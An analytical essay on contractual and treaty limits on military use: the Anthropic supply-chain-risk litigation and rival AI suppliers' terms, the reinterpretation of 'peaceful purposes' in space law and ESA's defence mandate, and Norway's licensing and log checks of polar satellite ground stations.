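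The 2018 act is broader. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority, Katsas and Rao, read it as covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. They held that motive is irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had said it had no remote "kill switch", but the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department cannot keep using old ones forever. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

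Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" appears in the 2018 act beside words such as "sabotage", so Congress meant deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises her as arguing that Anthropic did meet the definition. This is probably a slip, since it would have been an odd reason to dissent.)

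The majority's reading could also cover other developers' safety measures, a problem that Henderson's reading avoids. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI runs software that can block forbidden uses on classified networks. If motive doesn't matter, these measures could count as manipulating a product to deny its function. The secretary would still have to decide that a developer posed a risk worth acting on, but the definition would do little to limit that decision.

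#### Refusal or criticism

The courts also disagreed about why the department acted. The California court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had cited its hostility in the press as one reason the risk was rising. Nobody in the department had recorded a supply chain concern about Anthropic until the dispute became public.

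The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. It also argued that it would not have kept negotiating after Amodei's public statements if it had wanted to punish speech. But Lin thought officials could make a public example of the company while quietly pursuing a deal.

The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for wanting more regulation of AI. That finding is hard to reconcile with Lin's, though Lin also had to rule on Trump's and Hegseth's posts, which were much angrier in tone than the formal determination that the majority reviewed.

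Under Lin's ruling, other developers that refuse a contract term may lose the contract, but the government cannot punish them for explaining their reasons in public. Under the majority's ruling, the refusal itself can justify excluding them from the department's supply chain.

#### Fair procedure

Lin held that the department should have told Anthropic about its concerns before acting, partly because the company could easily have corrected the mistake about remote access. The D.C. Circuit's majority thought the need to move quickly justified giving notice afterwards. They also considered any error harmless, because the department sent Anthropic its supporting documents on 19 March, the company responded, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to reconsider.

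Under section 3252, Hegseth had to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Lin found only boilerplate on this point. She also found that the wrong official had assessed the risk. The department's rules give that task to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had done it while negotiating the contract. Letting one side's negotiator decide whether the other is a security threat is worrying even if his assessment was right.

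The government had a reasonable practical argument for a broad exclusion. Claude reached the department largely inside other companies' products, so declining to buy it from Anthropic would not have removed it. Lin noted that Michael's memo had not raised this problem, and answered that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded firms. But the rule she cited exempts commercial off-the-shelf items, which might well include a standard Claude subscription. The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" rather than examine how each contractor used Claude.

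#### Where the case stands

The D.C. Circuit's decision keeps Claude out of the department's systems, including when contractors supply it. Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic's other business, because it stops agencies from carrying out Trump's government-wide ban and removes Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with military contractors. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

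Parts of the government have still wanted Anthropic's help. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity. The California court cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, had begun deploying it. Lin thought this was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. The government offered her no evidence to explain the collaboration, though it might answer that using a model to find software flaws is less risky than relying on it in combat.

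### What rival suppliers accepted

The department's agreements with eight other companies for classified networks permit what it describes as "lawful operational use". Some of these companies still claim to have limits on weapons or surveillance. One way to compare those limits with Anthropic's is to ask whether they could ever stop the department from doing something lawful, as Anthropic's two limits clearly could.

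By OpenAI's account, the limit on autonomous weapons in its contract refers to the government's rules at the time of signing. The limit therefore allows any autonomous weapon that those rules already permitted, whereas Anthropic's limit would have forbidden such weapons. OpenAI's limit could forbid a weapon that the government's rules allow only if the government later relaxed those rules.

OpenAI may still have kept more practical control than Anthropic had, because it says it runs its own safety software around the classified model. If so, it is better able to notice if the department breaks its promise, although the promise it accepted is weaker.

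Google's reported terms cover both subjects on which Anthropic refused to compromise, but they allow either use with "appropriate" human oversight. If "appropriate" means more than the law requires, the terms also restrict lawful uses. But Google reportedly has no right to veto lawful operational decisions, so in practice the department decides what is appropriate.

xAI has published no comparable limit on its military contracts. Its agreement for classified networks has not become public either, so it may contain terms that outsiders do not know about.

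OpenAI and Google therefore seem to have shared some of Anthropic's concerns. Unlike Anthropic, they settled for wording that largely left the final decision on lawful uses to the department.

### How far a contract can carry a norm

For more than a year, Anthropic's contract terms applied its two limits to military use, at least on paper. The California court found that the department gave the company a top-secret facility clearance while the limits were in force, and that, apart from the dispute over the terms, government customers had only praised Claude's performance. No public evidence shows that the limits ever blocked an operation. The department came to oppose them because of a general policy about who should set the terms, not because Claude had failed in the field.

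Nobody outside the department can tell whether it obeyed the limits, because Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude. Even if it did obey, the limits may have prevented nothing, since the department may never have wanted to use Claude for either prohibited purpose. The dispute is therefore good evidence that a government will accept such terms for a while, but not that the terms change what its forces do.

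The limits also applied to the department only as long as it wanted to remain a customer. Anthropic has kept them, but the department's analysts now use models from companies that accepted looser terms. If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act instead, Anthropic might have lost its limits while still supplying the department, although a court might have ruled against him.

The September ruling makes it riskier for AI companies to refuse the military's demands. Bot Mutiny reports that Henderson warned in her dissent that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). It argues that the ruling widens the conduct that counts as a supply chain risk and leaves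 contractors less certain of their position. Anthropic could afford to refuse because it has many civilian customers, but a start-up that sells mainly to the military probably could not.

A defender of the ruling can reply that a developer can still safely decline by not selling to the military at all. The department had less reason to fear a company that stayed out than one already inside its systems that disagreed about how to use them. But if developers with strict norms stay out, the military will buy from those with looser ones.

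Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons or whether surveillance law is out of date. Anthropic's victory in August and defeat in September therefore do not show whether its limits were sound. Even the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions". Lin agreed that the department may choose any AI supplier it likes, so neither ruling gives a developer the right to make a military customer accept its terms.

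Congress could change that by writing the two limits into law. An "any lawful use" clause would then exclude both uses, and the limits would apply to every supplier, including those that had not asked for them.

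## How "peaceful purposes" came to be read in space law

Even in a binding treaty, a limit on military use can weaken if its main term is undefined. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the main international agreement on what states may do in space, refers to "peaceful purposes" without defining the phrase. In the late 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union both used the phrase to mean no military activity at all. Most governments with satellites now take it to allow any military activity that is not aggressive. The treaty's specific bans, such as the one on nuclear weapons in orbit, have not changed meaning in this way.

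### The wording of the Outer Space Treaty

The UN's Office for Outer Space Affairs reproduces the treaty's text in *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*. The preamble recognises humanity's common interest in exploring and using space "for peaceful purposes". A preamble helps lawyers interpret a treaty but imposes no duties of its own. The main binding limits on military activity are in Article IV, whose two paragraphs cover different places.

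The first paragraph of Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty applies to all of space. States may not put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth, install them on celestial bodies, or station them in space in any other way. The paragraph does not mention peaceful purposes, and it does not ban conventional weapons or military satellites.

The second paragraph applies only to the Moon and other celestial bodies, such as planets and asteroids, which states must use "exclusively for peaceful purposes". It bans military bases, installations, fortifications and manoeuvres there, and tests of any type of weapon. Military personnel, such as an air force officer serving as an astronaut, may still do scientific research or other peaceful work. Under Article XII, states must also open their stations and vehicles on the Moon to visitors from other parties, on a reciprocal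 basis and with reasonable notice. The treaty gives no similar right to inspect satellites in orbit.

The difference between the Moon and orbit was deliberate. *Mitigating International Norms Through Contestation* (Persoz, 2023) traces it through the negotiating records. In 1966 the Soviet probe Luna 9 landed on the Moon, and neither superpower knew who would land people there first or what useful materials they might find. Each had good reason to stop the other from using the Moon militarily, so both draft treaties reserved it for peaceful purposes. But the United States had been operating spy satellites in orbit since 1960 and did not want to give them up. India, Japan, Argentina, Brazil and several other countries asked for the same rule to cover all of space, but the superpowers refused.

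The superpowers' refusal to extend the "peaceful purposes" rule to orbit is good evidence of what the phrase meant at the time. If everyone had understood "peaceful" to mean "non-aggressive", the superpowers could have accepted the rule and kept their spy satellites, which attack nobody. Persoz concludes that they saw too great a risk that others would read the phrase as a ban on all military use.

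The result is still confusing. In Cesari, Blount and Salmeri's *Peaceful Purposes*, Blount asks what the general principle forbids if space is for peaceful purposes but not exclusively.

### Two readings of "peaceful"

The non-military reading of "peaceful" rules out all military activity. The United States supported this reading early on. In October 1957, less than a week after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, US representative Henry Cabot Lodge proposed international inspections to ensure that all launches were for "exclusively peaceful and scientific purposes". Grunert (2021), in *The “Peaceful Use” of Outer Space?*, notes that Lodge offered to start without waiting for agreement on other arms control questions. The Soviet Union rejected the offer. In March 1958 it proposed its own ban on military uses of space, but only if foreign military bases, most of which mattered to the United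 States, were also removed.

Smaller countries took up the idea. By 1964, according to Persoz, ten delegations had called for a binding rule covering all of space, one of them on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement, which added 47 more countries. They took "peaceful" to mean "non-military".

The treaty's text also supports the non-military reading, at least for the Moon. Article III already requires states to follow the UN Charter, which prohibits aggression, everywhere in space. If "exclusively for peaceful purposes" prohibited only aggression, it would add almost nothing. The treaty also bans fortifications on the Moon, even purely defensive ones, which fits the non-military reading. During the negotiations, the United States itself suggested the Antarctic Treaty as a model, and that treaty prohibits measures of a military nature.

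On the non-aggressive reading, "peaceful" rules out only aggression. Senator Albert Gore Sr. set out this view for the United States at the UN in December 1962, defining peaceful purposes as "non-aggressive and beneficial" ones. He proposed judging a space activity by whether it was consistent with the UN Charter and other international law, not by whether it was military. The "any lawful use" term that the US Department of War now wants in AI contracts works in much the same way, since it also replaces a separate limit with the limits already in law.

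Gore argued on practical grounds that nobody could draw a workable line between military and non-military uses of space. A weather satellite, for example, can help both a farmer and a bomber crew. This is a good objection to banning all military benefit from satellites, but a weaker one to banning satellites that armed forces build for their own use, because those are often easier to identify.

Another argument, made by Gantt (2003) in *The Concept of "Peaceful Purposes"/"Peaceful Uses"*, is that the right of self-defence recognised in the UN Charter implies a right to prepare, so states may keep defensive equipment in orbit. But states can keep a right of self-defence and still agree not to prepare for it in certain places, as they did for the Moon, where the treaty plainly forbids defensive bases. The better argument for military satellites is that Article IV bans only weapons of mass destruction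 in orbit.

American officials had practical reasons to prefer the second reading. Grunert quotes a 1959 Eisenhower administration policy that ordered a study of the phrase "peaceful uses of outer space" to define it "in a manner that would best serve the interests" of the United States. Reconnaissance satellites were the main concern, because they could show how many missiles the Soviet Union had.

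The United States drew little attention to its change of position. Persoz found only two occasions before the treaty, in 1962 and 1965, when American officials explicitly defined "peaceful" as "non-aggressive" at the UN, and none during the treaty negotiations. Even so, Hungary called the American meaning "improper", and India's delegate regretted it. The Soviet Union, France and Belgium described the rule for celestial bodies as a ban on military use.

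### Why satellites changed the majority view

Maogoto recounts in *The Military Ascent into Space* that the Soviet Union publicly defended the non-military reading while using space for military purposes itself. In 1981 it proposed a treaty against stationing weapons "of any kind" in space. This was narrower than its 1958 proposal, because an unarmed spy satellite is military but not a weapon.

Russia later moved from opposing all military use of space, at least officially, to opposing weapons there. Before Russia and China proposed a treaty on space weapons in 2008, more than 50 states attended informal meetings about the idea. Persoz cites records of those meetings in which "peaceful purposes" included "non-aggressive" military use. The draft treaty would have banned weapons in space while preserving the right of self-defence.

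France changed its position more openly. In 1980 it signed the Moon Agreement, a later treaty that repeats the rule on peaceful use, and declared that the rule meant no more than the UN Charter's ban on the threat or use of force. No government objected, but Persoz cautions that this may show a lack of interest in the Moon Agreement rather than agreement with France, since only 18 states had ratified the treaty by 2022.

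Reconnaissance satellites gave the superpowers a strong reason to oppose the non-military reading and made it less attractive to everyone else. Early-warning satellites gave each side about half an hour's notice of a nuclear attack, enough time to retaliate, which made a surprise attack less tempting. Other satellites let each side check whether the other was keeping its arms control promises. A country with no satellites could reasonably think these military uses made it safer.

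Navigation satellites created a different problem, because soldiers and civilians can use the same ones. The Global Positioning System (GPS) can guide both a fishing boat and an armoured column. In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces relied heavily on GPS, satellite communications and satellite images. To enforce a non-military rule after that, governments would have had to give up GPS or find a way to exclude its military users.

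According to Grunert, a US Air Force lawyer, most states with space programmes had accepted the non-aggressive reading by 2021. Every American president since Jimmy Carter had endorsed peaceful purposes in a national space policy and defined them to include national security. Grunert concludes that the American definition is so broad that it provides "no meaningful constraint" on what the country does in space, apart from the treaty's specific prohibitions.

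Persoz objects to letting practice decide the meaning. She attributes the change to a security dilemma, in which one state's attempt to protect itself makes others feel less safe, so they do the same. Once the United States allowed itself military satellites, its rivals had to accept the same reading or fall behind. She argues that they acted out of fear, not because they believed the treaty meant this. She would therefore give such practice less weight than the treaty's ordinary meaning and context.

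Her argument convincingly explains why governments changed their minds, but it would be hard to use against them. States make treaties and can agree on what they mean, and nearly all security agreements are partly motivated by fear. The argument is more useful for the Moon, where the treaty's context strongly supports the strict reading and there has been far less state practice of any kind.

Lawyers disagree about how secure that stricter rule is. In *Peaceful Purposes*, Salmeri reports "universal agreement" that all military activities on celestial bodies are illegal, even defensive ones. Persoz finds that diplomats in recent UN debates have defined "peaceful" as "non-aggressive" and have hardly mentioned the difference between the Moon and orbit. If the word loses its stricter meaning on the Moon too, the listed bans will still prohibit a base or a weapons test there, but unlisted military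 activities will be easier to justify.

The non-aggressive reading could loosen too. In 2019 France announced plans for satellites with lasers to defend its spacecraft against what its defence minister called "those who come too close". Persoz points out that self-defence is normally justified by an armed attack, and approaching another country's satellite is not one. In *False start*, Wiggins (2024) expects states to eventually accept offensive military uses of space as well.

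### Civilian satellite organisations

The same change took place inside organisations that governments had set up for civilian purposes. Intelsat, which ran a global network of communications satellites, is an early example. Its 1973 agreement barred use for "military purposes" only in specialised services. Armed forces used the public service, which carried telephone calls, telex messages and television and had no such restriction. Gantt writes that private and government messages were practically indistinguishable once on the network. Eutelsat, a European counterpart, had similar rules.

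Gantt takes both organisations as support for the non-aggressive reading. But Intelsat's agreement did not use the phrase "peaceful purposes", so it is weaker evidence of what the phrase means than of governments' wish to share a useful network with their armed forces. The agreement also shows that drafters could explicitly exclude military use when they wanted to.

Inmarsat, set up to provide satellite communications at sea, is a better test because its convention required it to "act exclusively for peaceful purposes", and navies used its satellites anyway. But a warship sending a distress call does not prove that the convention allowed military operations, and Gantt draws his conclusion cautiously.

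The partners in the International Space Station could not agree on what "peaceful purposes" meant. Near the end of their negotiations in 1988, they decided that each partner would judge whether activities in the modules it provided were peaceful. This let the project go ahead without a common limit, so an experiment might be acceptable in one module but not in another.

### The European Space Agency turns to defence

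Under Article II of its convention, the European Space Agency (ESA) promotes cooperation in space "for exclusively peaceful purposes". For 50 years after its founding in 1975, ESA presented itself as a civilian agency and disavowed any connection with defence, according to Breaking Defense's *ESA leaders greenlight $1.6 billion for new ‘non-aggressive’ space security initiative* (2025). But it helped develop systems with security uses, including Europe's Galileo navigation network and Copernicus Earth observation programme.

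In November 2025, ministers from ESA's member states met in Bremen and gave the agency a mandate to use space applications for "non-aggressive defence purposes". ESA (2025) called this "an historic change". European governments had become more worried about Russian threats to their satellites and less confident that the United States would provide the military space services they relied on.

#### The programme and its budget

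The new programme, European Resilience from Space, is meant to provide surveillance, navigation and secure communications to civilian and defence users. In *ESA Director General address, Brussels 28 October*, Aschbacher said that its observation satellites should revisit the same place in under 30 minutes and that its navigation signals should resist jamming. Countries would share spare capacity on their national satellites but keep control of them. Aschbacher hoped to launch the first satellites as early as 2028. By June 2026, officials had agreed on the main performance requirements for a European Earth observation programme for security needs, according to Aviation Week's *European Earth Observation Requirements Sign-Off Could Spur Extra Cash*.

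ESA first proposed a budget of about €1 billion, according to European Spaceflight's *ESA Proposes €1B Budget to Align European Space Capabilities for Defence*. Breaking Defense reported that ministers approved €1.35 billion, about 6 percent of the record €22.3 billion that members committed to ESA as a whole. Members also gave themselves until the following year to add more. Parsonson reports in *What does “exclusively peaceful” really mean?* that they pledged €166.63 million for the programme's Earth observation element, for which ESA had requested €100 million.

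#### The legal justification

ESA did not amend its convention. It told Parsonson that Article II prohibits only "aggressive activities that threaten or breach the peace", and that ESA and its members had "consistently" interpreted the article in line with the UN Charter and the Outer Space Treaty. ESA reasoned that because international law allows dual-use technology, it could develop what its members need for defence. In an interview reposted in Space4Peace's *European Space Agency launches into defence with military satellite plan*, ESA's director general, Josef Aschbacher, said the best proof that governments accepted this interpretation was that they had asked him to propose the programme.

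Aschbacher's argument is the stronger of the two. The governments that the convention binds also approved and paid for the programme, and no outside state has an obvious right to hold them to a stricter meaning. Sarah Madden, a space lawyer whom Parsonson interviewed, also thinks ESA is entitled to the broader reading. She notes that its members have voted for programmes with security aspects for at least 20 years.

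The claim of consistency is less persuasive. Madden also says that ESA stayed out of security and defence in its early years, and ESA described the new mandate as historic. ESA may have considered such work legal and chosen not to do it, but its decades of restraint are at least as easy to explain if its members once read the convention more strictly.

Another weakness in ESA's appeal to the Outer Space Treaty is that the treaty uses "exclusively" only for the Moon and other celestial bodies, where military activity is most restricted. ESA's convention says "exclusively peaceful purposes", but ESA reads the phrase in the looser sense that governments adopted for orbit. The treaty also clarifies the word with a list of banned acts, while Article II of ESA's convention has no such list, so a critic can't point to a particular act that ESA has promised to avoid. Klimburg-Witjes, a researcher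 at the University of Vienna, argues that this vagueness gives ESA much of its freedom to support its members' military activities.

#### Criticism of the new mandate

Parsonson accepts that Europe needs stronger defences and that no other European body could easily do ESA's job, but he worries about how defence work will affect the rest of the agency. Members committed just over €2.9 billion to human and robotic exploration, less than the €3.7 billion ESA had projected. Science missions have guaranteed funding, but exploration depends on voluntary contributions and has few military uses. Exploration still received more than the €2.7 billion of the previous three years, so the shortfall does not prove that money was diverted to defence, though Parsonson says the rise was less than inflation.

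He also fears that enemies will see ESA's facilities as military targets. In March 2026, a Hezbollah missile hit a commercial satellite ground station in Israel that the group had described as military. Parsonson found no sign that anyone plans to attack ESA's own ground stations, so this consequence of the new mandate is possible but not demonstrated.

### How far the listed bans have been tested

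According to *Space security governance* (Raju, 2026), no state has openly deployed any weapon system in orbit. As far as the public record shows, states have therefore obeyed the ban on orbiting nuclear weapons for almost 60 years. But they may have had little reason to break it. A country that can hit any city with missiles based on land or in submarines doesn't gain much by keeping warheads in orbit, where they are expensive to maintain.

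The closest early challenge was a Soviet system that American officials heard rumours about in the 1960s, which would have sent nuclear warheads through space to their targets. The treaty may not cover such a weapon, because a lawyer could argue that a warhead that comes down before completing an orbit was never placed "in orbit". Precise bans can therefore have loopholes, but both sides know which words are in dispute.

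The bans on the Moon have been tested even less. No country has a permanent station there, so none has had to choose between the treaty and a useful military base. Mining could be a harder test. Salmeri notes that, on a literal reading of the treaty, metal a company has extracted from the Moon is no longer part of a celestial body, so a state could use it to make weapons. He thinks this would defeat the treaty's purpose, but it is not on the list of banned acts.

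A list also fails to cover whatever its drafters left out. The United States destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in 1985, China did the same in 2007, and Russia has tested anti-satellite weapons more recently. Grunert confirms that space law does not prohibit such tests. Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system, includes interceptors based in orbit. Raju reports that President Trump committed $175 billion to it, while independent cost estimates range from $161 billion to $542 billion. Article IV does not forbid these interceptors if they carry no weapons of mass destruction.

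Governments have tried for decades to add to the list, with little success. The United States opposes the Russian and Chinese draft treaty because the draft does not properly define a weapon in space and has no strong means of verification. Both objections are reasonable, and a precise definition is much harder to agree on when the technology is dual-use. For example, a spacecraft with a robotic arm can remove debris or damage a rival's satellite. In 2025 the United States and Israel were the only countries to vote against the UN's annual resolution on preventing an arms race in space.

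The treaty's history suggests that a vague commitment to peaceful purposes will not stop armed forces from using technology they find useful, and that specific bans are harder to reinterpret. It does not prove that precise wording made the difference. Governments wanted spy satellites far more than nuclear weapons in orbit or forts on the Moon, so the bans on those might have survived in vaguer language too. An AI treaty that forbade a few named acts, such as letting a model launch nuclear weapons without human approval, would probably last longer than a promise to use AI peacefully, but perhaps mainly because few armed forces wanted to do those things.

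The comparison with AI law has a more basic limit, because the Outer Space Treaty restricts what armed forces may do, whereas the EU AI Act excludes military uses. Governments stretched the word "peaceful" to escape the treaty's restriction. A government that wanted fewer duties under the AI Act would instead have to stretch "military" or "national security" to cover more of its civilian work. The Court of Justice could reject such a reading, but the Outer Space Treaty set up no court that could have rejected the United States' reading of "peaceful" as "non-aggressive".

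## How Antarctica and Svalbard police peaceful use

In the polar regions, governments have partly turned "peaceful" into something officials can check, though the word lost much of its force in orbit. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 lets countries inspect each other's stations. A separate treaty bars the use of Svalbard, a group of Arctic islands, for "warlike purposes". Norway licenses every satellite that a ground station there may contact, and its regulator checks where the antennas pointed. Norway applies almost the same rules to its stations in Antarctica. The regulator's checks give good evidence of which satellites a station served, but very little evidence of what anyone did with the data.

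### The Antarctic Treaty and its inspectors

Article I limits Antarctica to peaceful purposes and bans "any measures of a military nature". The bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests it lists are only examples, so a government cannot defend another military measure on the grounds that the list omits it. The wording also leaves little room for reading "peaceful" as "non-aggressive", the interpretation that prevailed for orbit, since a purely defensive fort is still a military measure.

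The article still lets military personnel and equipment support research, so an inspector who finds uniformed staff and a military radio has to ask what they are there for.

Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty gives inspectors unusually strong rights. Countries that take part in decisions under the treaty can appoint observers, who may enter any station at any time and examine its buildings and equipment. Observers may also inspect ships and aircraft at the points where they load or unload. Each country must tell the others in advance about its expeditions, its stations and any military personnel or equipment it plans to bring.

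These rights extend to satellite ground stations, according to the Norwegian government's *Utkast til to forskrifter om etablering, drift og bruk av jordstasjon*, the consultation paper for Norway's current licensing rules. Norway may choose which researchers can visit a ground station and set conditions for them, but it accepts that it cannot choose observers under Article VII or set conditions for them.

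### What an inspection of a ground station can detect

A ground station sends commands to satellites and receives their data through large antennas. The polar regions are good places for one because many observation satellites circle the Earth over both poles, about 14 times a day. A station near the equator misses most of those orbits. Svalbard's main station can reach such a satellite on every orbit, and the Norwegian government calculated that Svalbard and Norway's Antarctic station together allow 26 downloads a day. More frequent downloads provide fresher images, which are useful for tracking both sea ice and warships.

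Inspectors can easily recognise a gun emplacement, but it is harder for them to tell what a ground station is used for. They can count the antennas, see where they point and ask for records, but they cannot read the data. Norway's polar stations send it straight to the satellite's owner in encrypted form, and the government says it has no legal basis for demanding the keys. A foreign observer on a short visit would be unlikely to learn more, and would see little evidence of what an antenna did the week before.

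Navigation satellite receivers are even harder to police, because inspectors could see everything at a site and still be unable to determine whether its use is peaceful. Systems such as the American GPS, the Chinese BeiDou and the European Galileo use receivers at known positions around the world to measure errors in their signals, so that operators can correct them. The corrections help both civilian and military users. Western governments have worried mostly about China's Antarctic stations, but the same problem applies to any country that hosts such a receiver. The equipment looks the same whoever benefits, and the treaty does not define how much military benefit makes a scientific instrument a military measure.

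Satellite internet also makes peaceful use harder to police. In 2026 China used its Guowang satellites to link research ships on an Arctic expedition with one of its Antarctic stations (Humpert, 2026, *China Tests Domestic Satellite Communication in Arctic As Polar Capabilities Expand*). Nothing about the test itself was military, but the same link could carry ice measurements or a submarine's position, and an observer looking at the terminal could not tell which.

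Article VII therefore works best for detecting things that are large, fixed and plainly military. It probably also deters governments from building them, since any rival could inspect the site. It is a poor way to find out what a dual-use machine does from day to day, because that requires continuous records.

### "Warlike purposes" on Svalbard

Svalbard lies about halfway between mainland Norway and the North Pole. A 1920 treaty gave Norway sovereignty over the islands but let citizens of the other parties live and do business there, which is why Russia still has a settlement at Barentsburg. In Article 9, Norway promised not to build or allow naval bases or fortifications on the islands, which "may never be used for warlike purposes". Unlike the Antarctic Treaty, the Svalbard treaty gives other countries no right to carry out inspections.

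A ban on "warlike" use seems narrower than a ban on "military" use. Norway holds that Article 9 rules out bases, fortifications and warlike use but not every military presence, so its coast guard and naval vessels can visit. Russia regards Svalbard as demilitarised. It has protested against the visits and complained that Norway hosts dual-use infrastructure on the islands. Norway's reading fits the wording better, because banning fortifications and naval bases would be an odd way to exclude all warships. Russia's complaint about infrastructure is stronger, since a satellite station on the islands can help an army fight even if no soldiers ever go there.

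Lawyers could defend a much looser rule for satellite stations than the one Norway adopted. According to Fandom's *Svalbard Satellite Station*, a wiki page and so a weak source, the law professor Geir Ulfstein concluded in a dissertation that the treaty would allow a station to download intelligence directly from military satellites. The page also cites Odd Olsen Ingerø, a former governor of Svalbard, for the narrower view that indirect military use of downloaded data does not breach the treaty.

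Norway avoided the dispute by leaving the treaties' wording out of its rules and writing a separate test with a safety margin. The government said it did not want a telecommunications regulator to interpret the treaties every time a company applied for a licence. It acknowledged that the resulting limits may be stricter than international law requires.

### How Norway licenses a satellite

The rules matter commercially because Svalbard has the world's largest commercial antenna park, SvalSat. It has more than 160 antennas, according to ArcticToday's *KSAT*. The Norwegian company Kongsberg Satellite Services (KSAT) runs both SvalSat and TrollSat, the Antarctic station.

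*Regulation concerning satellite earth stations on Svalbard* (2017), from the Norwegian Communications Authority (Nkom), sets out the licensing system. Nkom took over the main responsibility for supervision from the governor of Svalbard. A company first needs a licence to build and run a ground station, then a separate licence for each satellite the station will contact. Nkom makes a technical assessment of each satellite and consults the justice and foreign ministries before it decides.

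Under Section 7, a station may not exchange data with a satellite used for functions "specifically for military purposes". It also may not download data from any other satellite if the data will be available solely for military purposes or if someone wants it primarily for military use.

The first part depends on what the satellite does, whoever owns it. In the consultation paper, the Norwegian government gave the example of an army's weather or search-and-rescue satellite, which could pass. A private company's satellite could fail if it served military purposes. This makes it harder to evade the test by setting up a civilian company, but it requires Nkom to understand a satellite's sensors and its owner's plans.

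As an exception, a station may help any satellite in an emergency, including a military one, as long as it does not download data from the satellite's instruments. A second exception lets a station help a civilian satellite during launch without a separate licence. The government excluded dual-use satellites from the launch exception to avoid any doubt about military use.

#### Checking the antennas

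After licensing a satellite, Nkom needs to know that the station contacts only satellites on its list. Any station with movable antennas must record every satellite pass in which it sends or receives data, along with the commands that steered the antenna. It must keep these records for at least two years and document each year that its use complies with Section 7.

Nkom's *Tilsyn med satellittjordstasjoner på Svalbard og i Antarktis* (2026) explains how the regulator tests those records. Stations send their steering logs every day, and software compares them with orbital data that the United States publishes on the Space-Track website. Nkom can use a satellite's orbit to calculate its compass direction and height above the horizon, as seen from the station, at any moment.

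Suppose a log shows that an antenna followed a licensed weather satellite from 10:04 to 10:15. If the satellite was below the horizon at 10:04, or if the antenna traced a different path across the sky, the entry is wrong. To hide an unlicensed contact, the station would have to invent steering commands that matched the orbit of a licensed satellite. Daily copies make the logs harder to alter later, but a station might still succeed in falsifying them from the start.

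The logs work well because an antenna has to point at a satellite to communicate with it. Nkom can use data the station does not control to check where the antenna pointed, without having to read customers' messages.

It cannot use this method on fixed antennas aimed at a communications satellite that stays above the same point on Earth, because they need no steering and keep no such log. The Russian Satellite Communications Company has two of these at Barentsburg for telephone and data traffic. Inspectors looked at the antennas and the indoor equipment, but could not tell from them who had been talking to whom.

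Nkom's *Satellite communication* confirms that ordinary satellite broadband terminals need no licence if they are meant for general commercial use, so the system does not cover them at all. Inspecting every household's internet connection would be absurd, but the exemption means that the most general-purpose equipment gets the least scrutiny, even though soldiers can use it too.

The system is cheap. Before adopting it, the government estimated that Nkom would need two more full-time staff and 2.5 million kroner a year, which station operators would cover through fees. Nkom can order a station to stop a breach, and it can fine the station, withdraw its licence or close it down. The governor can also seal the building.

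### The satellites Norway refused

In 2022 Norway refused to let SvalSat serve two satellites, one American and one Turkish, because of their military purposes. Access to TrollSat was also requested for the American satellite, the Rapid Revisit Optical Cloud Imager. The US Air Force funded it, and the company that owned it stated on its website that it aimed to advance military technology. Bent André Støyva, a section manager at Nkom, told the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that the rules prohibit contact with a satellite that functions specifically for military purposes.

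The case is a good test of the rule because the satellite's job, as its name indicates, was to photograph clouds, and the government had said that a military weather satellite could be allowed if it served civilian purposes. Nkom evidently considered why someone wanted the images as well as what they showed. It also applied the rule to two of Norway's NATO allies, which makes it harder to argue that Norway enforces the rule only against its rivals.

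The owner made Nkom's decision easier by advertising the satellite's purpose. Nkom might have found it harder to refuse a company with the same satellite and a vaguer website, and applicants now know to leave such details out. The refusal also did not stop the satellite from working. The owner of a refused satellite loses some convenient passes over the poles but can look for antennas elsewhere. Receiving satellite signals on the Norwegian mainland requires no licence, and KSAT alone has stations in more than 27 locations around the world.

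Article 9 protects the status of a particular place, so its ban on using Svalbard can succeed even if the same activity continues in Tromsø. A rule meant to prevent an activity everywhere would need other countries to adopt it.

### What the inspectors found

Nkom inspected six licensed stations on Svalbard between 21 and 23 October 2025 and checked TrollSat electronically in November. It published the results on 12 March 2026. Stations received written notice on 2 October, almost three weeks before the first visit, so an operator could have removed evidence of a violation from the site, but altering the daily logs that Nkom already held would have been much harder.

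Nkom found that the stations largely followed the rules, except that KSAT had used antennas to contact satellites without a valid licence in three cases at SvalSat and four at TrollSat. The two Russian stations at Barentsburg had no breaches. One of them, run by Russia's Arctic and Antarctic Research Institute, has movable antennas, and its logs closely matched the satellites' orbits.

The seven breaches are not evidence of military use. A station that forgot to renew its licence for a climate satellite would be in breach, as would one that secretly contacted a spy satellite. Nkom did not name the satellites. It found that the logs at SvalSat generally matched the satellites' passes, which suggests that KSAT recorded its contacts honestly but failed to make sure it had permission for them.

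In April 2026 Nkom warned KSAT of a possible 1.5 million kroner fine for illegal satellite contacts from Svalbard and Antarctica. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Nkom News & Updates*, a news aggregator, traces the proposed fine to the November inspection and says KSAT had three weeks to respond. Defence24's *NATO defence contractor will service Chinese military satellites* reports that the warning concerned five satellites and, citing Newsweek, that this would be the second such fine in five months. Seven breaches could involve five satellites if KSAT contacted some of them more than once.

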